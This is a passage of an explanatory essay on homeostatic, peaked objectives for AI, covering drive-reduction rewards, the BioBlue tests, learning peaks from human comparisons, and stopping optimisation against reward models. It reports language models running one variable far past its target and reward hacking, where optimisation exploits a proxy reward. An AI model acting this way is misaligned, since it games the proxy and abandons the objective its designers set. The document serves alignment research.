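The shape of the penalty matters once the agent has other rewards. Suppose the agent also earns 2 units of commission per clip. Under the formula above, each clip beyond six adds only 1 to the penalty, so the agent keeps buying forever. With a squared penalty, its total reward is $2x - (x-5)^2$, which peaks at six clips. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) recommends penalties that grow much faster than the deviation for this reason. Performance gains can then outweigh small lapses in safety but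 not large ones.

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has argued for homeostatic goals in AI since 2017, and *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* brings those arguments together. Its central claim is that an agent has less reason to do anything extreme when its goal has an optimal zone than when more is always better. This is plausible for the quantity in the objective. A homeostatic goal does not protect quantities that the designer left out, although an agent that needs only five paperclips has much less reason to use up those quantities.

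### Rewards from falling need

The best-developed mathematics for such objectives comes from research on animals. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce drives, the urges that arise from unmet needs. Konidaris and Barto later built a learning agent whose reward was a weighted sum of drives, according to *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021). *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) then defined reward as a fall in drive.

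In their model, the animal's internal state $H_t$ lists the levels $h_{i,t}$ of several quantities at time $t$, such as glucose and temperature. The drive measures how far the state is from the targets, which biologists call set points:

$$D(H_t) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $n$ and $m$ are constants that shape the curve. If eating or drinking changes the state by $K_t$, the reward is the resulting drop in drive:

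$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive for a single need is the squared distance from its target. An office that starts with no clips then gets rewards of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 for the first five clips and −1 for the sixth, which are the marginal values from the original formula. Food likewise becomes less rewarding as an animal fills up, and punishing once it has had enough.

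When an animal has several needs, the largest tends to take priority. Suppose it is 5 units short of food. If it isn't thirsty, one unit of food gives a reward of 9. If it is also 10 units short of water, the same food gives only 1.8, while a unit of water gives 18.3. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

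They also proved that maximising these rewards keeps the animal as close to its targets as possible, but only if later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now, rearranging the sum for a task that never ends gives

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \left[D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})\right] = D(H_0) - (1 - \gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

When $\gamma$ is below 1, a higher total reward means smaller deviations. The last term disappears when $\gamma$ equals 1, so the agent loses no reward by straying as long as it eventually comes back. Suppose the office jumps from 5 clips to 25, stays there for ten days and returns to 5. Before discounting, the jump gives a reward of −400 and the return gives +400. The discounted total is about −260 if $\gamma$ is 0.9, about −4 if $\gamma$ is 0.999, and 0 if $\gamma$ is 1.

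This could matter to a designer who combines drive reduction with other rewards. A far-sighted agent with $\gamma = 0.999$ would accept those ten days of excess for a bonus of 5. If the designer instead subtracted the squared distance from the reward every day, the same excess would lower the agent's return by nearly 4,000.

Keramati and Gutkin also simulated agents that had to discover the target by trial and error. Each agent started 30 units from the target and could move up or down one unit at a time. One agent never strayed more than 40 units from the target in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. An untrained agent moves at random, so it rarely goes far in one direction before turning back, and it learns from each excursion that moving away is punished. The result depends on the small steps. An agent gets no such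 warning if it can order a million clips at once, or if the office printer breaks at the sixteenth clip.

A learning agent will sometimes deliberately move away from its target to counteract a disturbance it predicts. This reduces deviations if the prediction is right but adds to them if it is wrong. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over several days, they learned to warm up at the signal. When the experimenters then gave the signal without the alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent behaves in the same way.

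The agent also has to judge how each action will change its state. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate the benefit of food from its taste, which would explain why saccharin is rewarding despite having no calories. They explain overeating of very tasty food similarly. So a peak in the objective doesn't protect an agent that misjudges how much it is getting.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews later work that extended these rewards to deep neural networks, camera images, continuous movement and physical robots. This work shows that agents can learn from homeostatic rewards in fairly complex settings, but it mostly tested whether an agent could look after its own simulated body, not whether it would respect limits that protect people.

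### Curves that flatten without turning down

Economists often use concave utilities, commonly the logarithm, under which each extra unit adds less than the one before. If the office valued clips at $10\ln(1+x)$, five clips would be worth 17.9, twenty would be worth 30.4 and three million would be worth 149. The marginal value, $10/(1+x)$, becomes very small but never reaches zero, so an agent that could get clips without giving anything up would never stop. Bounded transformations of a reward model's scores also level off without decreasing.

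Pihlakas assigns homeostatic rewards to needs that can be overfilled, such as food, and concave rewards to open-ended means, such as money. Both improve on a plain sum when an agent divides a budget between goods.

Suppose an agent can buy up to 10 units in total of goods $A$ and $B$, and $A$ is 1% more valuable. The table compares a linear sum ($1.01a + b$), a concave sum ($1.01\ln(1+a) + \ln(1+b)$), and a homeostatic sum that penalises each good's squared distance from a target of 3.

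| Units of $A$ and $B$ | Linear | Concave | Homeostatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | **10.10** | 2.42 | −58 |
| 7 and 3 | 10.07 | 3.49 | −16 |
| 5 and 5 | 10.05 | **3.60** | −8 |
| 3 and 3 | 6.03 | 2.79 | **0** |

Under the linear sum, swapping a unit of $B$ for a unit of $A$ always gains 0.01, so the agent keeps swapping until it has no $B$ left. Economists call this outcome a corner solution, and they call goods that trade at a fixed rate perfect substitutes. Under the concave sum, each additional unit of $A$ is worth less the more $A$ the agent has. The best split is 5.03 units of $A$ and 4.97 of $B$, and even if $A$ were twice as valuable, it would be 7 and 3. Only the homeostatic agent leaves part of its budget unspent.

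A linear sum leads to a corner only when the agent can swap the goods at a constant rate. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation site example, the true reward was a plain sum of four attributes, but the best outcome was 5 of each because each additional unit of one attribute required giving up more of the others than the previous unit had.

### Learning agents in a small grid world

Pihlakas tested whether standard learning methods could handle homeostatic rewards on a 5 by 5 grid. Agents searched for food or drink and lost points when the level in their body was too low or too high. The trained agents used three common reinforcement learning algorithms and practised for about a million steps. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, received one 400-step practice episode as text, then took one test with the rewards hidden. The table shows average scores when the layout changed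 between training and testing.

| Task | Random moves | Trained agents | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 0.50 to 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food near a target | −90.75 | −92.35 to −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink near targets | −181.76 | −184.61 to −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

A short set of handwritten rules solved both homeostatic tasks, while every learner did about as badly as random movement. Using the same layout for training and testing helped only a little, and the best learner still scored −72.91 on the food task.

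These scores don't show whether the agents ate too much or too little, since both lose points. With the fixed layout, two of the trained agents scored exactly −92.75, the same as GPT-4o mini, and −185.50 on the task with two needs. They probably all settled into the same extreme behaviour, either eating constantly or not eating at all.

### BioBlue

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid and presented the task only as numbers. At each step, a language model saw the current levels, its latest rewards and the history of earlier steps, then replied with how much to consume. The instructions described the rules and asked it to optimise for the best rewards. Rewards for homeostatic variables followed an inverted U with a tolerance band, while open-ended goods gave diminishing returns.

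The researchers ran GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku ten times in each environment, for 100 steps per run.

| Environment | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | Harvest potatoes steadily, leaving enough to regrow | GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude took too much |
| One homeostatic variable | Keep it near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
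| Two homeostatic variables | Keep both near their targets of 100 | Both models often pushed one far above its target |
| Two open-ended goods | Divide up to 10 units per step between them | Both models often put everything into one |

The most extreme run came from GPT-4o mini with two homeostatic variables. Consumption was unlimited and the variables didn't compete, so the model could have kept both on target.

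| Step | Amount of $B$ consumed | $B$ relative to target | $A$ relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | +3 | +4 |
| 10 | 10 | +24 | −2 |
| 31 | 15 | +309 | +6 |
| 35 | 35 | +418 | +6 |
| 47 | 85 | +1,038 | +2 |
| 99 | 325 | +10,984 | −6 |

From step 31, the model increased its consumption of $B$ by 5 at almost every step. It kept $A$ under control throughout the published part of the log, so it had not simply become incoherent. Consumption could not be negative, so the model could lower $B$ only by consuming nothing and waiting for random changes. Even at 7 per step, the largest downward change in the published logs, the return from 10,984 would take over 1,500 steps.

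Other failures were smaller or started later. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both variables for 41 steps, then let $B$ rise to 232 above its target. In another, $B$ was already 31 above its target when the model began consuming 5 units of it at nearly every step. Claude's published example is much milder. Claude almost always chose 0 or 7, and one variable drifted to 15 above its target.

In one run with the open-ended goods, Claude gave everything to $A$ from step 11 on and finished with 1,076 of $A$ and 154 of $B$. An even split would have produced 615 of each. If the rewards were logarithmic, another unit of $B$ would have been worth seven times as much as another unit of $A$ by the end. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped considerably, but some runs still failed.

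### How much BioBlue establishes

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta describe the same experiments in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*. They report that some runs succeeded to the end, but that models usually did not recover once they had begun to drift. The team did the work largely during a hackathon in early 2025 and identified the failures by reading the logs. They published the data but no aggregate scores, explaining that averaging would hide failures that begin at different steps and cancel out runs that favour $A$ against runs that favour $B$.

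That is a good reason not to average the levels, but the paper could still report how many runs failed and when. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether a run to 11,000 is typical or the worst of ten. In *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (2025), Pihlakas later proposed a "Runaway Index" that would score how often models drift and how early.

Both models date from 2024 and were small even then. Nobody seems to have published a repeat on models from 2026, so it is unclear whether the failure persists. The closest evidence comes from longer and more complicated tasks. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each ran a simulated startup for a year, with three attempts per model. Only three models consistently ended with more than the initial $200,000, although the best averaged $1.27 million. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October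 2026) still lists drift from the original goal as a failure of agents on long tasks. Neither paper shows models overshooting a target, and a startup can fail for many other reasons.

BioBlue also doesn't test training on homeostatic rewards, since the models only read their rewards as text and their parameters stayed fixed. The experiment shows that these two models could not reliably follow a homeostatic objective described to them. The grid-world agents did learn from such rewards and also failed, but the successes that Yoshida and colleagues review show that this failure isn't inevitable.

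### Why the models drifted

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations, including self-imitation. A language model predicts what comes next, so after many steps it may continue the pattern in its own recent answers instead of following the instructions.

The logs support this quite strongly. The runaway to 11,000 was mostly an arithmetic sequence. In the run where $B$ rose to 232 above its target, GPT-4o mini's last choices for $B$ included 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, in that order. A model trying to maximise $B$ would not count down, and one trying to restore balance would have chosen zero immediately. With the open-ended goods, the same model began with an even split, moved one unit from $A$ to $B$ at each step until it reached 0 and 10, and stayed there for the rest of the run. Even its potato harvest settled into a repeating 2, 3, 4.

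The rules of the test may have made such patterns look like maximisation. A sequence can rise forever but can't fall below zero, so a model that only continued sequences would sometimes end up far above its target. But both models did well with one variable under the same rules. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours self-imitation as the explanation and calls it an open question why the failure appears only with several objectives. Two variables may be harder to track, so that the model relies more on its earlier answers. The grid-world result complicates this, because GPT-4o mini failed there with a single need, although it also had to navigate without seeing rewards.

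Another explanation is that models default to maximising when they are uncertain, perhaps because of their reinforcement learning training. This fits the direction of the worst failures, but it fits the potato test poorly, since GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its limit of 20 and then took only 2 to 4 at a time. It also doesn't explain why the model maximises one variable while carefully regulating the other.

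Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suspect linear aggregation, since a model trained on a weighted sum of rewards might learn to favour corner solutions. They point to a 2022 Anthropic paper that used linear weighting for helpfulness and harmlessness, and suggest training with concave rewards instead. A learned preference for corner solutions could account for the failures with a shared budget. But with two independent homeostatic variables, even a linear sum of the rewards is highest when both are on target, so to explain the run to 11,000, the model would also have to ignore the downturn in $B$'s own reward. And a model trained on a weighted sum doesn't necessarily combine rewards that way in a new task.

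Pihlakas and colleagues also suggest that long repetition shifts a model's internal activity towards more erratic behaviour. They compare this with boredom or fatigue in people, but warn against taking the comparison too literally. They cite a related result from Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which models ran a simulated vending machine. Every model failed in some runs, with no clear link to when its memory for text filled up. The failures in BioBlue also began long before that point.

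Pihlakas's blueprint includes several experiments that could separate these explanations:

- **Hide the history.** The current levels are enough to choose the best action, so the model doesn't need its earlier answers. If it starts 300 above the target with no history and still consumes more, self-imitation cannot be the cause. If it waits, a default to maximising becomes much less likely.
- **Insert a fake runaway.** Experimenters can add a rising sequence to the history of a model that has behaved well. A model that imitates itself should continue the sequence.
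- **Shorten the history gradually.** If self-imitation is responsible, failures should become rarer as the model sees fewer of its own answers.
- **Train on good examples.** A simple rule can generate balanced runs for the model to learn from. If this ends the failures, developers have a practical remedy, though success would not identify the original cause.

Changing the number of objectives, and whether they share a budget, would also help test whether linear aggregation causes one-sided choices. If it does, these choices should be common when goods compete for a budget and rare when they don't.

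### Knowing the target

Even an agent that follows a homeostatic objective perfectly needs the right target. An animal's targets are set by what it needs to survive. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) stresses that these targets aren't arbitrary, because an agent with a vulnerable body becomes less able to look after itself as its state moves away from them. An office has no such built-in target for its number of paperclips. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), the targets stay fixed throughout training, which works when the designer already knows what they should be.

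A wrong target does limited harm if it is close. An agent that aims $e$ clips away from the true peak leaves the office with a value of $25 - e^2$:

| Target | True value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 25 |
| 7 | 21 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −24 |

The office therefore benefits from any target between zero and the harm limit of ten, whereas an agent that maximises the clip count has no such margin for error. A tolerance band reduces this margin. With a target of 7 and a tolerance of 2, the agent may settle on nine clips, which are worth only 9.

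The right target can also change. If the office doubles its staff, an agent with a fixed target will resist making the extra clips that people now need. Yoshida and colleagues describe versions in which the target changes over time. Opponent-process models, in which an initial benefit triggers a delayed harm, can also make the peak depend on past use. In both cases, the designer has to specify how the peak moves as well as where it starts.

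## Learning a peak from human comparisons

A homeostatic objective needs a target, but the designer often doesn't know what it should be. Human comparisons can help locate it, because most people can choose between two options even when they can't name the ideal amount. A reward model trained on these choices can learn that the reward falls past some amount, but only if its formula allows such a fall and the choices include options beyond the peak.

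### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the probability that someone prefers option $b$ to option $a$ as

$$P(b \succ a) = \sigma\big(R(b) - R(a)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

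where $R$ is the true reward. The larger the difference in reward, the more reliably people pick the better option. If office workers chose paperclip orders this way, with $R(x) = 10x - x^2$, 73% would prefer five clips to four and 98% would prefer five to seven. Training adjusts a learned reward $\hat{R}$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(\hat{R}(\text{winner}) - \hat{R}(\text{loser}))$.

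A learned reward that is linear in the number of clips, $\hat{R}(x) = wx$, can only rise, fall or stay flat as $x$ grows. If workers compare orders of up to five clips, the learned $w$ is positive, and three million clips get a higher reward than five. If they compare orders spread evenly from zero to ten, the preferences for more and for less cancel out, so $w$ is zero and all orders get the same reward, although the workers clearly prefer five. Using the logarithm of the count has the same limitation.

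A quadratic reward, $\hat{R}(x) = w_1x + w_2x^2$, can rise and then fall. Fitting it to enough comparisons recovers $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = -1$, which put the peak at five clips. This can work even if nobody sees an order above five, because preferences weaken as orders approach the peak. But they would weaken in the same way if extra clips sat unused in a drawer and did no harm. The quadratic predicts a fall beyond five because of its formula, and we can't tell from workers' choices among orders of up to five whether that prediction is right. A neural network can take almost any shape, so its reward beyond five clips might rise, fall or level off.

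This matters for language models because, as Ackermann and colleagues describe, people usually compare answers from an initial model, before reinforcement learning changes it. If that model rarely writes too much, the comparisons contain little evidence that an answer can be too long. Developers can collect new comparisons as the model changes, which is expensive, or use a KL penalty to keep its answers close to the ones people judged.

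### Halving the interval

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a model in which each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it, so preference peaks at that point. *PAL* (2024) applies Coombs's model to aligning language models, as an alternative to the usual way of learning rewards from comparisons.

If value falls equally fast on both sides of a peak $p$, someone who prefers $b$ to a smaller amount $a$ must have a peak above the midpoint:

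$$b \succ a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{a+b}{2}$$

Each choice therefore rules out every possible peak on one side of the midpoint. Suppose the designer knows only that the office's peak lies between 0 and 16 clips.

1. Workers prefer seven clips to nine, so the peak is below 8.
2. They prefer five to three, so it is above 4.
3. They prefer five to seven, so it is below 6.
4. They are indifferent between four and six, so it is exactly 5.

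Without noise, ten well-chosen comparisons divide the interval by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A range of a thousand clips shrinks to less than one.

The approach extends to options that differ in several ways, such as answers that vary in both length and formality. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) considers a person who ranks $n$ options by their distance from an ideal point in $d$ dimensions. It shows that an algorithm that chooses its questions well can recover the whole ranking with on the order of $d \log n$ comparisons on average, while sorting without that structure takes on the order of $n \log n$.

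### Noise and lopsided curves

Simple halving is fragile because a single wrong answer discards the half that contains the peak. If each answer is right 90% of the time, all ten are right only 35% of the time. A safer method gives every possible peak a probability and updates all of them after each answer, so later answers can correct earlier mistakes.

The choice of pairs also matters. With the office's quadratic value, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

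$$P(b \succ a) = \sigma\big(2(b-a)(p-m)\big)$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the pair. As the midpoint approaches the peak, the choice becomes a coin toss. A wider gap between the options makes it clearer again, which is also how *PAL* describes the ideal-point model: a greater difference in distance from the ideal makes for a less noisy answer.

But wide pairs are risky if the curve is lopsided. All the pairs in the table have a midpoint of 4.5, just below the true peak of 5, so workers should prefer the larger order. In the last column, value falls twice as steeply above the peak as in the symmetric case.

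| Pair of orders | Choose the larger, symmetric curve | Choose the larger, steeper above the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 and 6 | 95% | 88% |
| 2 and 7 | 99% | 73% |
| 1 and 8 | 99.9% | 12% |

With the lopsided curve, 88% of workers prefer one clip to eight, so the midpoint rule wrongly places the peak below 4.5. Asking more people would only make the designer more confident in this error. Narrow pairs avoid the error but need more answers. For the pair of four and five, the majority of eleven independent answers is right about 95% of the time.

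When several quantities matter, "closer to the ideal" can be ambiguous. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) tests which of five rules people follow when neither option is their ideal. In one example, the ideal budget for three items is 40, 30 and 30. A budget of 55, 35 and 10 misses the ideal by a total of 40 points, while a budget of 20, 15 and 65 misses it by 70. But the first budget gives one item only a third of its ideal share, and the second gives every item at least half. A rule based on the total difference favours the first budget, and a rule based on the item furthest below its ideal share favours the second. A designer who assumes the wrong rule will therefore infer the wrong ideal from people's choices.

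Forcing people to choose also wastes information. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) cites evidence that pairwise choices can be difficult, unstable or made with little confidence, and that a forced choice can hide indecision. Indecision is useful near a peak. A worker who calls four clips and six clips equally good has shown that the peak lies between them, whereas a forced choice would record a random preference for one.

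### What a ranking leaves out

Even perfect comparisons don't reveal the curve's absolute height. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), the Bradley-Terry model identifies the reward only up to a constant that may differ for each prompt. Adding 100 to the value of every clip order would leave all the choices unchanged. The peak would stay at five, but total value would fall to zero at about sixteen clips instead of ten.

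People can still locate the harm limit if one of the options is to order nothing. If the limit is ten clips, they will prefer nine to none, prefer none to eleven, and be indifferent between ten and none. Comparisons for language models are usually between two answers, so they can show which answer is better but not whether either is better than no answer.

The size of a disaster is harder to learn. Twenty clips are worth 225 less than five, but suppose a reward model estimates the difference as only 10. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, about one person in 22,000 would choose the twenty if the difference were 10, and practically nobody would if it were 225. A thousand comparisons would almost certainly be unanimous in both cases, so they would hardly help to correct the estimate.

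The error matters once the agent has to weigh risks. Suppose it can order four clips for certain, worth 24, or use a supplier who delivers five clips 99% of the time and twenty the other 1%. The gamble is worth 22.75, but the mistaken reward model assigns it 24.9, so the agent takes it. Lamparth and colleagues point out more generally that two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies. Asking people to compare gambles could reveal how bad they think a disaster would be, although they may judge very small probabilities poorly.

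### People with different peaks

Suppose three workers value $x$ clips at $4x - x^2$, $6x - x^2$ and $20x - x^2$, so their peaks are at 2, 3 and 10. The average of their curves is $10x - x^2$, which is the office's own curve and peaks at five clips. None of the workers wants five clips. For the worker who wants two, the harm limit is four, so five clips are worse than none.

The economist Duncan Black studied preferences like these in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making* (1948). Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along one line and each person's value rises to a peak and then falls. Black showed that when preferences are single-peaked, the median peak beats or ties every other option in a majority vote. In the office, the median is three clips. Three beats any larger number because the workers who want two and three both prefer it, and it beats any smaller number because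 the workers who want three and ten both prefer it.

The median is also hard to manipulate. If the worker who wants ten clips claims to want 31, the average peak jumps from 5 to 12, but the median stays at 3. But the median doesn't account for how strongly people feel. By the workers' own curves, five clips give a higher total value than three, because the worker who wants ten gains more than the other two lose. Neither the average nor the median is safe if one person's harm limit must never be crossed.

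Pooling everyone's choices into one reward model loses even more information. Suppose half of a group likes short answers best and long ones least, and the other half has the opposite preference. Every comparison between short, medium and long answers then splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent and tossed a coin. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set of reward models whose disagreements match those of the people who made the choices. This preserves the split on each pair, but the paper notes that pairwise data alone cannot recover people's judgements over larger sets of answers.

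Recording who made each choice helps, but people rarely provide enough choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed conversations in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 language models. At least 24% of the people asked for longer or more detailed answers at least once, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. These are probably underestimates, because the detection rules caught only about a fifth of such requests. People differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, and those who had asked for shorter answers rewarded it less. But with a median of only six conversations per person, information about the individual improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of the group as a whole.

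### Harm that builds up

People who judge one output at a time can also miss harm that comes from repetition. If workers review each order separately, they will rate an order of five clips as ideal every time. After four such orders, the office has twenty clips, which has a value of −200. The workers could catch this if they saw how many clips were already in the drawer, or if they compared whole months of orders.

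Some harms appear only after a rater has judged a response. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined how students replied to an AI tutor. Each additional 100 words from the tutor was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Harder problems may have caused both the long explanations and the confusion, so the study doesn't show that shorter answers would help. But if length does confuse students, a rater who sees only the explanation will miss that effect.

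### Can reward models tell when an answer is too long?

Response length, which researchers can measure exactly, is the best-studied test of whether reward models learn a peak.

The human data are a poor guide to how people rate long answers. Chen and colleagues found that, of the twelve features they measured, length had the strongest link with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation went with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. But the median answer had only 57 words, so many were probably below the ideal length. Their main model was also linear in the logarithm of length, so it couldn't represent a peak.

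In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on human comparisons, then trained a small network that could fit a curve to predict the reward from length alone. The predicted reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. The dip might be the start of a learned peak, but the longer answers may also have been worse in other ways.

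The study's other results suggest that the reward models had not learned when to prefer brevity. The model based on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with people 81% of the time when they preferred the longer answer and 57% when they preferred the shorter one. For Gemma2-9B, the second figure was 48%, slightly worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues then trained the Qwen model to ignore the fitted curve, which lowered the first figure to 74% and raised the second to 66%. This training treats the whole effect of length as bias, although the researchers acknowledge that people may genuinely prefer more detail.

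The right length also depends on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) used the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers to separate comparisons in which length seemed to matter from those in which it didn't. They compared their own method, which adjusts the weight on length to suit the prompt, with an ordinary reward model and an earlier correction called ODIN.

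| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors where length mattered | Errors where it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 19% | 64% |
| ODIN | 58% | 45% | 39% |
| Adjusted to the prompt | 63% | 30% | 47% |

ODIN nearly removed the link between reward and length, but it made many more errors where people had good reason to want a longer answer. The adjusted model avoided many of these added errors. However, its length component is designed to rise with length, so the prompt changes how much length counts but doesn't set a length beyond which an answer is too long.

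Newer reward models sometimes penalise length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics questions. Each question had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171) and a padded correct answer (477). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer |
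|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model gave correct answers barely higher rewards than wrong ones, but it gave padded answers much higher rewards. In the four newer models, padding lowered the reward, often enough to put a correct answer below a wrong one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. The newer models may therefore have learned to penalise long answers to mathematics questions in general, without learning the ideal length. On a broader benchmark, their rewards still tended to increase with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This would fit a reward that peaks at an intermediate length, but it would also fit models that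 reward length differently for different kinds of question.

A better test puts options on both sides of the ideal. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with five language models that judge answers directly, without training as reward models. One set of pairs compared an answer with a version expanded by filler, and another compared a complete answer with a truncated one. Claude picked the complete answer over the truncated one 96% of the time and mildly disfavoured the filler (−0.12, where zero means no preference). This is the pattern we would expect if its preference peaked at an intermediate length. But the pairs differed in content as well as length, so Claude may have been judging completeness and relevance rather than length.

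Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, found signs of the same thing. They trained a language model with a reward based only on word count and scored its answers with a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model. The scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell. Penalising repetition made the fall much smaller, and adding a reward for relevance to the question largely prevented it. The fall was apparently due more to repetitive and irrelevant text in the longer answers than to length itself.

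Developers who don't trust the reward model to find a peak can create one by subtracting a fixed penalty per token. The total reward then peaks where the learned reward from one more token equals the penalty. For example, if the learned reward were $10\ln(1+u)$, with $u$ the length in hundreds of tokens, a penalty of 4 per hundred tokens would put the peak at 150 tokens, and a penalty of 8 would put it at 25. The developer's choice of penalty would determine the ideal length, regardless of what people preferred.

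Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with length penalties of 4 and 8 per hundred tokens. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Confidence and accuracy stayed the same in training runs without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence that it removed one bias without introducing another. They recommend checking the length, confidence and sycophancy of a model's answers after optimisation, because tests on a fixed set of answers can't detect changes in the answers the model gives.

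## Where to stop when optimising against a reward model

A developer who can't improve a reward model any further can still choose how hard to optimise against it. This is like choosing the dose of a drug. As optimisation gets stronger, true reward often rises to a peak and then falls, even when more true reward would always be better.

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to best-of-$n$ sampling in 2022. It rises to a peak and returns to its starting level at twice the peak's distance, where distance is the square root of the KL divergence. The two points are much further apart in number of candidates, because the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is only about $\ln n - 1 + 1/n$. If the peak is at a distance of 1.5, the developer reaches it with about 25 candidates and returns to the starting level with about 22,000. Using 50 candidates instead of 25 would still keep 98% of the gain.

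Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained language models on several reward models at once. Each reward had a value beyond which quality started to fall, which they called its proxy point, and they added constraints to keep training from pushing any reward past it. The proxy points depended on how the rewards were correlated, so finding them one reward at a time could give the wrong values.

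### Softer ways to select

Khalaf and colleagues study two alternatives to best-of-$n$ that give the developer finer control.

Soft best-of-$n$ draws $n$ candidates and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the candidate's proxy reward. When $\lambda$ is zero, all candidates are equally likely to be picked. As $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-$n$.

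Best-of-Poisson draws one candidate plus a random number of others, set by a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, and keeps the top scorer. The developer can adjust the strength smoothly by changing $\mu$. Khalaf and colleagues show that it comes very close to the policy with the most proxy reward for its KL divergence, using at most 0.007 nats more than necessary. This efficiency doesn't prevent harm if the reward is wrong, and its advantage over plain best-of-$n$ may be small in practice. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found that best-of-$n$ already came close to the best possible trade-off on safety and summarisation tasks, while three common training algorithms fell well short.

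### A curve with a peak at ten candidates

Suppose the proxy reward $x$ is an answer's percentile, so it is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true reward is $x - x^{99}$. The two agree closely for most answers. The true reward peaks at 0.94 near the 95th percentile and then drops to zero at the very top, where answers score well by exploiting the proxy. The best of $n$ candidates has probability density $nx^{n-1}$, so its average true reward is

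$$f(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+99}$$

| $n$ | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.09 |

The derivative is zero at $n = \sqrt{99}$, or about 9.95, so ten candidates are best. Khalaf and colleagues call this point the hacking threshold. Beyond it, the true reward falls even though the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. At 99 candidates, the developer has lost all the benefit of selecting.

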